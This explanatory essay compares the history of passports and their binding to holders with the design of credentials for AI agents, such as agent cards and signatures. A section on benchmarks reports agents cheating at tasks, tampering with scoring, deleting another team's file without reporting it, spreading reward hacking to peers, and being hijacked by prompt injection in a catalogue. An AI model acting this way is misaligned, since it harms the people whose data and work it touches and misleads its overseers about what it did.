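# Passports and the Identification of AI Agents: From Written Descriptions to Photographs and Attested Credentials

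## What passports and agent credentials are for

A passport is a travel document that a government issues so that officials in other countries can learn who a traveller is and which state they belong to. A border officer has usually never met the traveller and has no time to investigate, so the passport lets the officer rely on what the issuing government says about them.

AI agents now raise a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, software, tools and memory that let it act towards a goal, for example by searching a catalogue, placing an order and booking delivery. When an agent contacts a company that has never dealt with it, the company needs to know whose agent it is and what it is allowed to do. Engineers and standards bodies have proposed signed digital credentials for this purpose, and some designers call theirs passports. The name implies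 that designers of agent credentials can learn from the history of travel documents.

### What a passport certifies and what a visa adds

*Passports*, in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines a passport as a travel document "attesting to the identity and nationality of the bearer". The State Department may issue one only to a US national. An adult's passport normally lasts ten years, but it becomes invalid sooner if the Department revokes it or records a report of its loss or theft. The passport remains government property, and the government can demand it back.

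A passport does not give its bearer the right to enter another country. The destination state decides whom to admit, and may also require a visa. According to the U.S. State Department's *What the Visa Expiration Date Means*, a visa shows that a consular officer has reviewed an application and found the person eligible to travel to a port of entry for a specific purpose. An immigration officer at the port then decides whether to admit the traveller and for how long, regardless of the visa's expiry date, according to the department's *About Visas*. In the European Union, "mere possession" of a visa also confers no automatic right of entry, under Article 30 of *Regulation (EC) No 810/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the original text of the EU's Visa Code.

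A passport and a visa can also be physically separate. A visitor whose passport has expired, but whose US visa inside it is still valid, may travel with the old passport and a new one from the same country. The border officer checks the visa in the old passport and, if they admit the visitor, stamps the new one. In the EU, a visa is a sticker that normally goes in the passport. If the state granting the visa does not recognise the passport, it puts the sticker on a separate sheet, and the visa is valid only in that state.

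### Issuers, holders, verifiers and checkpoints

A passport is a kind of credential, which is a statement about its holder that an issuer makes and a third party can check. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2025) is a standard for digital credentials from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. Drafts of the standard define the roles that the rest of the subject depends on.

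- The issuer asserts claims about a subject and creates the credential from them. For a passport this is a state.
- The holder possesses the credential and presents it. The examples that W3C gave in a 2024 draft are students, employees and customers.
- The verifier receives the credential and processes it. Employers, security personnel and websites are the examples in a 2023 draft from W3C.

A checkpoint is any point where passage or access depends on that check, such as a border desk or the web address where a supplier's software accepts orders. The holder of a credential is usually its subject, but a parent may hold a child's credentials and a pet owner may hold a pet's. Similarly, an organisation could hold a credential whose subject is its AI agent.

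A passport is portable, unlike a staff badge, which opens only the issuing company's doors. A portable credential works at checkpoints that the issuer does not run, where verifiers know nothing else about the holder. The verifier does not have to contact the issuer each time, although a US consular officer may verify a US passport when a foreign government requires it.

A credential can pass the check and still contain false claims. In another 2023 W3C draft, a verifier first establishes that the credential is authentic and current, then applies its own rules before relying on the claims. Similarly, a border officer may find that a passport is genuine but the traveler's story is implausible.

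*Guidance on examining identity documents (accessible)*, from the British Home Office's National Document Fraud Unit, asks checkers to make sure that a document is genuine and that the person presenting it is its rightful holder. It distinguishes several kinds of abuse. A counterfeit is a complete imitation of an official document. A forgery is a genuine document that someone has unlawfully altered, perhaps by swapping the photograph. A fantasy document looks official but comes from no recognised authority. In impersonation, a look-alike presents someone else's genuine document.

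A credential's binding is whatever ties it to its rightful holder and nobody else. Imposture is the use of a genuine credential by someone other than that holder, and it succeeds where the binding is weak. UKVI, the British visa and immigration service, therefore tells caseworkers that applicants must show that the identity they claim exists and belongs to them. Applicants must also link the biographical details to themselves, for instance with a valid passport whose photograph resembles them.

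### What an AI agent consists of

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a language model that works out what to do next. The harness is software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. It may also pause the agent until a human approves a step. The scaffold is additional software that gives the model particular tools, memory and access to outside services. The agent runs in a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without such a loop as an agent.

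Because software is easy to duplicate, this report distinguishes an agent's configuration from its instances. A configuration is the combination of model, instructions, tools and software version. An instance is one running copy of it, with its own history of interaction. An operator can start a thousand instances from one configuration, a problem that passport offices have not faced with people. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts.

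Suppose a hospital runs a purchasing agent and permits it to spend up to £10,000 on gloves. The agent asks for a quotation from a supplier's sales agent, which it has not dealt with before, and uses sub-agents, other agents to which it assigns part of the task, to arrange freight. The hospital is the principal. If the purchasing agent presents a credential, the supplier is the verifier, whether its sales agent or a simpler program does the checking, and the supplier's ordering interface is the checkpoint. The issuer could be the hospital, the vendor of the agent software or a trade body. Identifying the freight agents is separate from determining how much of the hospital's authority passes to them.

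### Identifying, authenticating and authorising

The supplier has three things to settle before it ships anything, and they are easy to run together.

Identifying an agent means establishing which agent it is supposed to be and whose it is, for example the hospital's purchasing agent. Authenticating it means establishing that the party sending the messages really is that agent. Authorising it means deciding what it may do. The hospital's permission covers an order for £9,400 of gloves, but not one for £12,000 of gloves or £9,400 of office chairs, even if the supplier is certain which agent placed the order.

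At a border, the name and number in the passport identify the traveller, comparing their face with the photograph authenticates them, and the officer's decision to admit them, with or without a visa, authorises their entry.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat the three separately for agents. On identification, they ask what information an agent's identity must include, and whether that information should be fixed or change with the task. On authentication, they ask what would count as strong evidence and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. On authorisation, they ask how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict which actions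 it will need.

Everyday practice is much looser. In NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, two NIST engineers describe people handing their own passwords to agents, which leaves no reliable way to tell the person's actions from the agent's. They also criticise long-lived API keys, secret strings that a program sends with its requests. Such a key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If the hospital's agents shared a key, the supplier could conclude only that somebody had that key. The NIST engineers want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to be tied to the user or system that operates it.

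### Across organisational boundaries

How much a credential has to do depends on what the two sides already share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and sets all the rules. If the purchasing agent dealt only with the hospital's own stock-control agent, the hospital's IT department could look both up in its records. Trust here comes from provenance, meaning direct knowledge of where an agent came from.

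In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules that they have agreed or that a mediating party has set. For example, a marketplace for medical supplies could admit hospitals and suppliers as members, vouch for each to the other and expel those who break the rules. Each organisation governs its own agents but cannot inspect or stop those of other organisations.

Open environments have no central authority. The hospital's agent might find an unfamiliar supplier through a web search and write to it directly. Reid and colleagues say that each side should then distrust the other by default, and contain and verify every interaction. The only common rules are the shared standards that participants choose to adopt.

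An organisation's deployment decisions determine its tier, regardless of how capable its agents are. It can also change tiers without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that if a company builds a service for human customers and classifies it as internal, a customer may send an agent to use it, leaving the company dealing with a system it does not govern.

An internal directory is enough inside one organisation, and a marketplace operator can issue credentials to its members. A portable credential would matter most in the open environment, where an agent most resembles a traveller at a foreign border. Booth and colleagues leave that case out of the first phase of NIST's project and concentrate on uses inside enterprises, where organisations keep more control. They say that later phases could take up public-facing agents.

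Accounts differ on how often agents already cross these boundaries. Otsuka and colleagues write that agents now run real transactions across organisations, mostly without continuous human supervision. Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, describe more limited use in mid-2026. Most of the agents they describe either help staff internally, with output that people or programs can check, or do tightly limited outside tasks such as answering customer queries. Reid and colleagues could not yet say what viable uses exist for highly autonomous agents that deal with outsiders, though consumers' own agents were starting to use companies' services. Their evidence is more detailed, and it suggests that the hospital's glove order is somewhat ahead of common practice.

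### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Digital credentials, including the chip in a modern passport, depend on a few cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing £10,000 to £100,000 in a purchasing mandate gives a completely different hash. A good hash function makes it impractical to find two files with the same hash, so comparing hashes is a quick way to detect an alteration.

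A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. To sign a file, the signer combines its hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

The check is of little use unless the verifier knows whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular party. The body that signs the certificate may need a certificate of its own, and so on, until the chain reaches a key that the verifier already trusts.

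In a US electronic passport, the chip holds the personal details from the printed page, a digitised photograph, a unique chip number and a digital signature that protects the stored information. The hospital could similarly sign a file stating that its purchasing agent may spend up to £10,000 on gloves. Signatures deal well with most of the abuses that the National Document Fraud Unit describes. Altering the file invalidates its signature, and a counterfeiter does not have the private key needed to sign a new one. A fantasy document fails as long as the verifier accepts only issuers it recognises. Impersonation is still possible because a copy of a signed file carries an equally valid signature, so the signature cannot show that whoever presents the file is the agent it describes.

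### The argument from passports

Passports used written descriptions, and later photographs, to link the document to the traveller. The case for applying that history to AI agents is an argument by analogy, which infers from some similarities between two cases that they are similar in another respect. The argument has four premises.

1. Strangers who deal with one another across borders need portable credentials, because the verifier has no knowledge of its own to go on.
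2. Written descriptions bound those credentials to their holders poorly, since many people can fit the same few words.
3. Photographs bound them better, since an officer can compare a picture with a face.
4. AI agents that meet across organisational boundaries are in a relevantly similar position to travellers.

The analogy suggests that agents need a counterpart to the photograph that ties a credential to its rightful holder more closely than words can. The written description corresponds to the agent card, a file in which an operator publishes the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. One candidate for the photograph's role is attestation, in which hardware or a host system usually provides signed evidence of which software is running.

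## Written descriptions of travellers and of agents

A description is a list of features that a verifier compares with whoever presents the credential. "Aged 23, dark complexion" is a description, and so is a line in an operator's published file stating that its agent orders medical supplies. A feature helps only if the verifier can observe it at the checkpoint and most other people who might present the document lack it. An officer can see a traveller's height, but many travellers are equally tall. The traveller's home village would rule out more people, but the officer cannot see it.

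### Chinese passes

The Han dynasty, which ruled China from 202 BCE to 220 CE with one short break, required travellers to show passes (*zhuan*) at fortified gates and river crossings. In *Accounting for Status*, a dissertation on excavated documents, Zheng (2024) translates an ordinance of about 186 BCE on what a pass had to contain. Officials had to write down the traveller's rank, county and village, then age, height, complexion and any visible marks or blemishes. They also had to record the colours and markings of the traveller's horses. Officers at the gate checked the party against the pass before letting them through.

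Archaeologists have found many of these passes at garrison sites on the north-western frontier. One belonged to Zuo Xiang, aged 23, from Heshang village in Henan commandery. After his rank, name and age, the entry reads, in Zheng's translation, "Height: seven chi, two cun; dark complexion, carrying one sword". A *chi* was about 23 centimetres and a *cun* was a tenth of that, so Zuo Xiang was about 1.66 metres tall.

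Zheng also tabulates five other passes from the frontier. All five holders were seven *chi* two *cun* tall and had a dark complexion. One of them, from Suiyang county, was 23, the same age as Zuo Xiang. The two men could have exchanged passes and an officer would have found nothing wrong with the age, height or complexion of either. The entries that distinguished them were name, home and rank, which are not physical traits. The physical part of the description did little to tell one man from another, perhaps because men of that height were very common on the frontier roads, or because clerks wrote a customary figure for anyone of ordinary build.

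A written description could still expose a gross mismatch. Zheng retells a court case from 197 BCE about Lan, a judicial clerk from Qi in the east, and Nan, a noblewoman he had escorted to the capital under a resettlement order. They married on the journey, but she needed official approval to go back with him. Lan tried to take her out through the Hangu Pass on a document belonging to a man named Yu. He had her wear a man's cap, lie down in the carriage and pretend to be ill. Officials arrested them both, and Zheng infers that the check against the document gave her away. The court spared Lan the death penalty but had him tattooed and sent him to convict labour.

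To guard against forgery, Han officials also filled a groove in the wooden pass with clay and pressed a seal into it. An officer on the road could see from the seal which office had issued the pass, and from its condition whether anyone had tampered with the document. The World of Chinese (2026), a magazine, retells the story of Lord Mengchang, an earlier statesman who fled the state of Qin after one of his followers altered the party's pass to give everyone a new identity. A seal would have made that harder, but it did not prevent Lan from using somebody else's pass.

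The Han also used tallies (*fu*), which an official checked by fitting two halves together. Shih (2022), in *The Production, Positioning, and Use of Exit-Entry Tallies (Fu)*, examined two wooden slips under high magnification and concluded that they were the left and right halves of a single tally. Matching the halves did not depend on what the traveller looked like, so a thief could use a stolen tally, as with any such token.

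Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), merchants from outside China had to carry a pass called a *guosuo*. *A medieval Chinese passport?* (Jia, 2021) describes one from 732 that belonged to Shi Randian, a merchant descended from the Sogdians, a trading people of Central Asia. It consists of three sheets pasted together. Shi Randian had finished his business in Guazhou and asked for the pass for his return west, because garrison officials had given him trouble on the way out. The sheets list his three companions (Kang Lushan, Shi Nufen and a family slave) and ten donkeys. They also record the towns he had travelled through and the officers who had let him pass. One official stamped his seal across the join between two sheets so that nobody could swap one of them unnoticed.

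In Jia's translation, the pass does not mention height, complexion or scars. An officer could count the people and donkeys, ask the companions their names and compare the route with the seals. A thief would have had trouble reproducing this description of a party and its journey. Jia thinks the pass protected the merchant for that reason, since anyone who stole his goods would lack the right papers to sell them. However, a relative travelling with the same companions and animals would have fitted the description just as well. Tang law forbade holders to lend a *guosuo* to anyone, including family, which suggests that officials knew of the problem.

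### English letters and the king's valet

English travel documents began as safe conducts, letters that promised in the king's name that the holder could travel unharmed. The earliest known reference to them in English law is in an Act of Parliament of 1414. From 1540 the Privy Council, the monarch's body of advisers, granted travel papers, and the word "passport" came into use at about that time. Monarchs signed passports themselves until 1685, when a secretary of state could sign instead. The passport was a single sheet that named the holder and asked officials to let them pass. Its authority came from the signature, and an officer checking the holder's identity had little except the name to go on.

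Britain is an exception to the account in many short histories of the passport, in which photographs replace written descriptions everywhere. British passports seem to have carried no physical description until 1914, and Lord Palmerston, as foreign secretary, had refused to add one. Before the description and the photograph arrived, almost together, in the passports of the First World War, British passports had relied on a name and a signature. French and American passports did carry descriptions in the nineteenth century, under printed headings such as height, forehead, eyes, nose, mouth, chin, hair and complexion. The claim that written descriptions bound passports poorly to their holders therefore has to rest on countries that used them, such as China, France and the United States.

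The best-known failure of a travel document in this period involved hardly any description. In June 1791 Louis XVI, by then a virtual prisoner of the Revolution, fled Paris with his family on a pass in the name of a Baroness de Korff. The royal children's governess played the baroness and the king played her valet. Passes for the nobility usually listed servants by function, without describing them. This pass covered a valet, so an official who checked it against the king in his valet's clothes would have found nothing wrong. By the usual account, a postmaster named Drouet recognised the king partly from his portrait on the paper currency and raised the alarm that stopped the party at Varennes.

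### How many people fit one description

A longer description fits fewer people, and simple multiplication shows how far that goes. Suppose that a passport office sorts people into ten heights, four eye colours, five hair colours, six age bands and three complexions. The number of possible descriptions is

10 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 3,600.

If all of them were equally common, about 278 people in every million (1,000,000 ÷ 3,600) would fit any given one.

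Whether this is good enough depends on how many passports the impostor can choose from. Someone who finds a lost passport in the street has one chance in 3,600 of matching its description, so a careful officer would nearly always notice the mismatch. A dealer with 1,000 stolen passports has about a 24% chance of holding at least one that fits a particular customer.

Real descriptions identify people less precisely than the calculation implies. People are not spread evenly across the categories. If 80% of the population had the same complexion, each of them would share a full description with about 667 people in a million. Some features also tend to occur together. Fair hair often goes with blue eyes, so recording both adds less information than it would if they were independent. Finally, officers have to allow for error. An officer who also accepts the height and age bands on either side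 of those recorded will accept nine combinations instead of one, which raises the number of matches from 278 to 2,500.

The remedy is to add more detail. Each extra feature halves the number of matches if half the population has it and it is unrelated to the others. Nine such features would reduce 278 matches to about one half, so most descriptions would fit only the holder. A single rare scar can reduce the matches by as much, which may be why the Han ordinance required officials to record blemishes. Human bodies differ in so many ways that a clerk could, in principle, add detail until the description fitted only one person.

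### Ten thousand copies of one agent

That remedy does not work for software. Suppose a vendor starts 10,000 copies of a purchasing agent from one configuration, and one of them works for the hospital in the earlier example. The glove supplier's description of the hospital's agent includes the model, and all 10,000 copies fit it. They would all still fit if the supplier added the software version, the list of tools, the full text of the instructions and a hash of every file. Adding a feature to a person's description can cut the number of matches to a half, a fifth or a tenth, but adding a feature of the configuration excludes none of the copies because they all share it.

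The description now specifies the configuration perfectly, but it cannot distinguish one instance from another. If a dishonest wholesaler runs another copy and wants to charge its own gloves to the hospital, its agent will fully match the description.

The copies differ in their message histories and start times, and each may hold its own secret key. These are facts about an instance, so even a longer description of the configuration will not include them. The vendor could also give each copy a serial number, but another program that has seen the number can send it too.

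An impostor does not need a genuine copy of the agent, because any program can reply with whatever name and version number the supplier expects. A traveller who is 1.66 metres tall cannot become much taller for an inspection, and the border officer can see the traveller's body. A verifier must be able to observe a feature at the checkpoint, but the supplier sees only messages and so cannot observe much of what a written description of an agent contains.

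### Agent cards and model cards

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, provides for agent cards. An operator can publish its card at a standard web address where other agents will look for it. The hospital's card might contain the name "Medical supplies purchasing agent", a web address for messages, two skills (requesting quotations and placing orders) and the kind of login the agent requires.

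The supplier can test some of this by connecting to the address, trying the login and seeing whether the agent produces a sensible order. The name is harder to test, because a skill describes a job, as "valet" did on the pass of 1791, and plenty of other agents can order gloves.

A model card is a document in which a model's developer describes the model's purpose, test results and known weaknesses. It covers only the model, which is one part of an agent. Thousands of operators may build on the same model and add different instructions, tools and memory, so two agents that share a model card may behave quite differently. The supplier also cannot learn from the model card whether the hospital's agent runs on that model, and would have to rely on the hospital or on other evidence.

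Agent cards and model cards also differ from the Han pass in who writes them. A private traveller in Han China could not write his own pass. According to research that Zheng summarises, he applied to a district official, who checked the particulars with the village chief, and the county prefect or a deputy then approved and issued the document. The operator usually writes the agent card, and the developer writes the model card. An unsigned agent card is like a letter of introduction that a traveller has written about himself. Operators and developers know their products better than any outsider does, but they also have a commercial interest in describing them favourably.

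### What a signature on a card proves

An operator can sign its agent card. If the hospital signs its card, the supplier can be sure that the card came from a holder of the hospital's key and has not been altered. An attacker who replaces the web address on the card with their own will invalidate the signature, and the hospital will find it hard to deny later that it published the card.

However, the hospital can sign a card that exaggerates its agent's skills or contains an honest mistake. If the vendor wrote the card and the hospital signed it unread, the signature shows only that the hospital accepted the vendor's account.

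The signature also covers only the file, not the software the file describes. Suppose the hospital signs the card on Monday and the vendor moves the agent to a cheaper model on Tuesday. When the supplier checks the card on Wednesday, the signature is valid because nobody has changed the file. It would still be valid if an attacker had taken control of the agent through a malicious message.

The signature does not prevent impersonation either, since any agent can download the public card and present it. The clay seal on a Han pass had the same limit. Yu's pass could have been entirely genuine even though Nan was the one lying in the carriage. To connect the card with the sender of the messages, the supplier needs something that only the sender can do or show, which a published description cannot provide.

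### Why the kind of agent still matters

A description that fits 10,000 agents can still be useful if those agents tend to behave alike. A supplier may be unable to tell which copy sent an order, but it would like to know how often agents of that kind break the rules.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, offers evidence of this sort. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has published scores for 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the firm ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary.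 One agent, asked to free space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

The rates differ enormously. The table gives a selection, from Gray Swan and Faisal.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
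| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

At these rates, the model at the top would cheat in about 8 of 1,000 runs and the one at the bottom in about 628. A supplier that knew which model it was dealing with could reasonably accept small orders from the top model without a human check and require one for the bottom model. It would need to know the exact model because the developer's name is a poor guide to the cheating rate, with Google's models appearing near both ends of the range.

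Faisal notes that the confidence intervals are wide. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but the order of models with similar rates may not mean much. The rates also depend on what counts as cheating and how well testers detect it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses an automated monitor to find such cases and treats its results as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some.

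A model that rarely cheats may still be unsafe in other ways. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a supplier's catalogue. Faisal reports that the ranking changes on this test, with Google's newest models among the strongest. The hospital and the supplier may also care about different scores, because the hospital's main risk is a catalogue that hijacks its agent, while the supplier's is an agent that cheats to get a better price.

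All of this assumes that the supplier knows which model it is dealing with. If its only evidence is the agent card, it is relying on the operator's word. The more weight suppliers put on such scores, the more an operator running Gemini 3.8 Flash gains by writing "GPT-6.2 Astra" on its card, and the operator's signature on the false card would still be valid.

Even an accurate description of an agent's model leaves out what has happened to that copy of it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the rate reached 94% when the teammate's cheat had succeeded. On a new problem with no teammates' submissions to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared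 with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Two copies of the hospital's purchasing agent could therefore match the same card in every detail and still pose very different risks to the supplier, depending on what each had seen before placing the order.

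## What the photograph added to the passport

An accurate description does not show that the party presenting it is the one it describes. For that, a credential needs a strong binding to its holder. A passport must contain something that matches the holder, such as a list of features or a picture, and the issuer must secure it so that nobody can replace it. The Han pass was well secured by a seal pressed into clay, but its description, "dark complexion", did little to identify the holder.

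A photograph improves the match with the holder. Whether that prevents a fraud depends on the kind of fraud.

### Three frauds

A fraudster may alter a genuine passport, counterfeit a new one, or commit imposture by presenting somebody else's.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes threats to agents' credentials that correspond to these frauds. The paper proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one user's chat session. The ID would contain a unique identifier and other facts, such as past incidents or the name of the company running the system. A supplier that receives an ID can rely on it only if the ID has not changed since its author created it, the named author actually created it, it belongs to the instance in question, and the supplier trusts the author. The table shows how an attacker could break each of the first three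 conditions.

| Passport fraud | Threat in Chan and colleagues | Example with the hospital's agent | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration | Tampering: changing an ID on its way to the recipient | An attacker deletes a past incident from the hospital's ID | An encrypted connection |
| Counterfeiting | ID spoofing: creating an ID and attributing it to someone else | A wholesaler writes its own ID in the hospital's name | The author's digital signature |
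| Imposture | Instance spoofing: using a genuine ID for another instance | A wholesaler attaches the hospital's ID to its own agent | Tying the ID to each output |

The match is inexact because Chan and colleagues define tampering as something that happens in transit, whereas a traveller who alters a passport usually does so beforehand. The author's signature covers alterations made beforehand.

For the third threat, Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable statements of origin to images and other content. The company running the hospital's agent could similarly tie the ID to each message, so the supplier can check where an order came from. An owner could still lend out an ID, or buy goods with it and pass them on, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. Chan and colleagues think owners may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could permanently damage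 its reputation.

A photograph mainly guards against imposture. It does little against counterfeiting, because a counterfeiter can put the customer's own portrait in the false passport. It also gives people a new reason to alter genuine passports, since replacing the picture makes a stolen one match its new user. Issuers therefore still needed the seal. The U.S. Department of State's *Executive Order No. 2519A* (January 1917) called for a seal that covered part of the photograph but not the facial features.

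### Whose passport Carl Lody carried

Popular histories often trace passport photographs to Carl Hans Lody, a German naval reserve officer who spoke fluent English. According to *Carl Hans Lody*, an account by the British security service MI5, he left Hamburg on 14 August 1914 with an American passport in the name of Charles A. Inglis. He landed at Newcastle on 27 August and went to Edinburgh to report on the Royal Navy. A military court convicted him, and a firing squad shot him at the Tower of London on 6 November.

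Sources disagree about where Lody's passport came from. The BBC's *How have passport photos changed in 100 years?* calls it fake, while Marsden, in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Object*, says it was someone else's. The Western Front Association, a historical society, says only that German naval intelligence "had acquired" it. The Comms Museum says Lody got it from a US consulate by pretending to have lost an earlier one.

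The best evidence comes from the real Charles A. Inglis, of Chicago. The Kingston Gleaner's *No Passports* (1914) reprinted a New York World editorial published eight days after the execution. According to the editorial, Inglis was in Berlin when the war began, and his passport went to the German Foreign Office for approval and never came back. He told the State Department this himself and had to get a duplicate. *A Remarkable Spy*, a 1915 account of the trial, fits his story, since a visa on the passport placed its bearer in Berlin on 4 August. The consulate version doesn't explain why Inglis's passport went missing.

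Lody's passport was therefore almost certainly genuine, and his case is one of imposture. He did not need to alter or counterfeit a passport, because Inglis's passport did not show Inglis's face.

American passports normally carried a written description, so either Lody fitted Inglis's well enough or nobody compared him with it carefully. No passport check exposed him. MI5 intercepted his first message because he sent it to a Stockholm address that MI5 already knew was a cover for German intelligence. The police who arrested him in Ireland learned his real name from a tailor's ticket in his jacket. A photograph of Inglis might have stopped Lody at Newcastle, but German intelligence might also have found him the passport of a man he resembled.

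### The American order of December 1914

The U.S. Department of State's *Rules Governing the Granting and Issuing of Passports in the United States* (1914), dated a week after Lody's execution, still required a written description but no photograph. A witness also had to swear that the applicant was who they claimed to be. Photographs became compulsory with applications on 21 December 1914, according to the US National Archives' *Passport Applications*.

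The official reason for the change was concern about passport fraud. William Jennings Bryan, the secretary of state, defended American neutrality in a letter to a senator on 20 January 1915, which survives in abridged form as *Letter from William Jennings Bryan to the Chairman of the Senate Committee* (1915). The fuller text in the U.S. Department of State's *Diplomatic Correspondence with Belligerent Governments Relating to Neutral Rights and Duties* (1916) reports signs of a systematic plan to obtain American passports by fraud so that German officers and reservists could get home safely. The Justice Department had recently arrested at least four Germans who had allegedly posed as American citizens to get passports. Bryan predicted that the new rules, including a photograph under the State Department's seal, "will doubtless prevent any further misuse of American passports". The magazine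 *Diplomatic Courier* attributes the change to Lody's execution, but the same article gives him a part in the sinking of the Lusitania, which happened six months after his death, so it is unreliable.

A photograph does little to prevent the fraud in those four cases. If a German convinces the State Department that he is American, the department will issue him a passport with his own photograph, and he will match it at every border. Only the department can prevent this, by checking applications more carefully.

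Photographs were more useful against imposture, another part of the trade. American Heritage, a history magazine, describes a bureau in lower Manhattan run by Hans von Wedell, a German reserve officer and former newspaper reporter. He collected genuine passports from naturalised Germans and paid poor men on the Bowery ten or twenty dollars for theirs. His staff photographed each customer and gave him the passport whose written description best matched the picture. Hundreds of these passports got past the British. The magazine calls the office a forgery bureau, but these passports were genuine, and the scheme depended on written descriptions that fitted many men. If the passports had contained photographs, von Wedell would have had to find each customer a passport from someone who looked like him.

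Misuse did not end, as Bryan had predicted, and some of it took another form. In June 1915, according to Papers Past's *American Passports*, a New Zealand newspaper report, a captured spy named Rosenthal confessed that the head of the German spy system had shown him false American passports on proper parchment. Rosenthal said he had also seen forged dies for the United States seal. The spymaster, whose name the newspaper spells "Priecer", was probably Fritz Prieger, the naval intelligence chief who had recruited Lody. His service had used another man's passport in August 1914, and by the following summer it could apparently forge its own. This change would be expected if photographs had made imposture harder, but a single confession cannot show that they caused it.

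### The British form of February 1915

In the post *British Passport Centenary*, passport historian and former immigration officer Lloyd (2015) says that the British government hurriedly added a description and a photograph to passports after it began to unmask German spies with "misappropriated passports". Officials used a large rubber stamp to print a grid for the description on existing passports and attached photographs wherever there was room in the margin. On 1 February 1915 the government introduced its first passport designed to carry a photograph, a pink sheet that folded into blue cardboard covers and had a page for the description.

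The BBC attributes both requirements to the British Nationality and Status of Aliens Act 1914, probably by mistake. The Act dealt with who counted as a British subject, and British governments issue passports under the royal prerogative, which doesn't require a statute. Parliament passed the Act in August 1914, before Lody landed at Newcastle, so it cannot have been a response to his case. Lloyd describes an administrative decision and does not mention the Act. The BBC itself reports that a traveller, Bassett Digby, complained in 1915 about the "high-handed methods" of the Foreign Office, which had changed his description of his face from "intelligent" to "oval". The confusion may have arisen because the Act came into force in January 1915, just as the new passports were appearing.

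The first passport photographs varied widely. Lloyd shows one cut from a family snapshot, with a stranger's arm visible at the edge. Arthur Conan Doyle sent in a picture of himself standing with his wife while their sons sat in a dog cart. The Department of External Affairs' *Regulations Respecting Passports* (1915) shows that Canadian passports of August 1915 had spaces for two photographs, one of the bearer and one of his wife. By 1926 British applicants had to supply two identical prints showing the full face, without a hat.

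British passports went on listing features such as height and eye colour beside the photograph for decades, because a black-and-white portrait does not show how tall someone is or the colour of their eyes. An impostor now had to resemble the picture and fit the description. American passports also combined the two, as in the National Museum of American Diplomacy's *Ambassador Sheldon Whitehouse’s 1914 Special Passport*.

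### How well passport officers match faces

Experiments show that comparing a stranger with a passport photograph is much harder than recognising family and friends. People may assume the two are nearly as easy because they recognise those they know even in bad photographs. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office who checked faces daily and had done so for more than eight years on average.

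In the main test, 34 students played passport applicants and went from desk to desk, giving each officer a card with a code number. When the officer typed the number, a laptop showed either the student's own photograph or one of another student. The students could not see the screen, so their behaviour could not reveal whose photograph it was. The officer had ten seconds to accept or reject the photograph. The 30 officers rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.

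This test was easier than real passport control in some important ways. The photographs were a few days old, whereas a passport photograph may be several years old. White and colleagues also chose each impostor from a diverse group of 17 students of the same sex, while a criminal can search much more widely for a look-alike or change their appearance. But the small images and limited time made the test harder.

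Two years later, White and colleagues ran a second test, in which 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs on a screen. Each pair contained a new picture and either a two-year-old one or the photograph from a current official document. Together, the two groups recognised only 70.9% of the pairs that showed the same person and rejected 89.4% of the pairs that showed different people. Officers took much longer to decide than students, but were only slightly more accurate, and in just one of the four conditions. On a standard face-matching test, officers scored 79.2% against 81.3% for the general population, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

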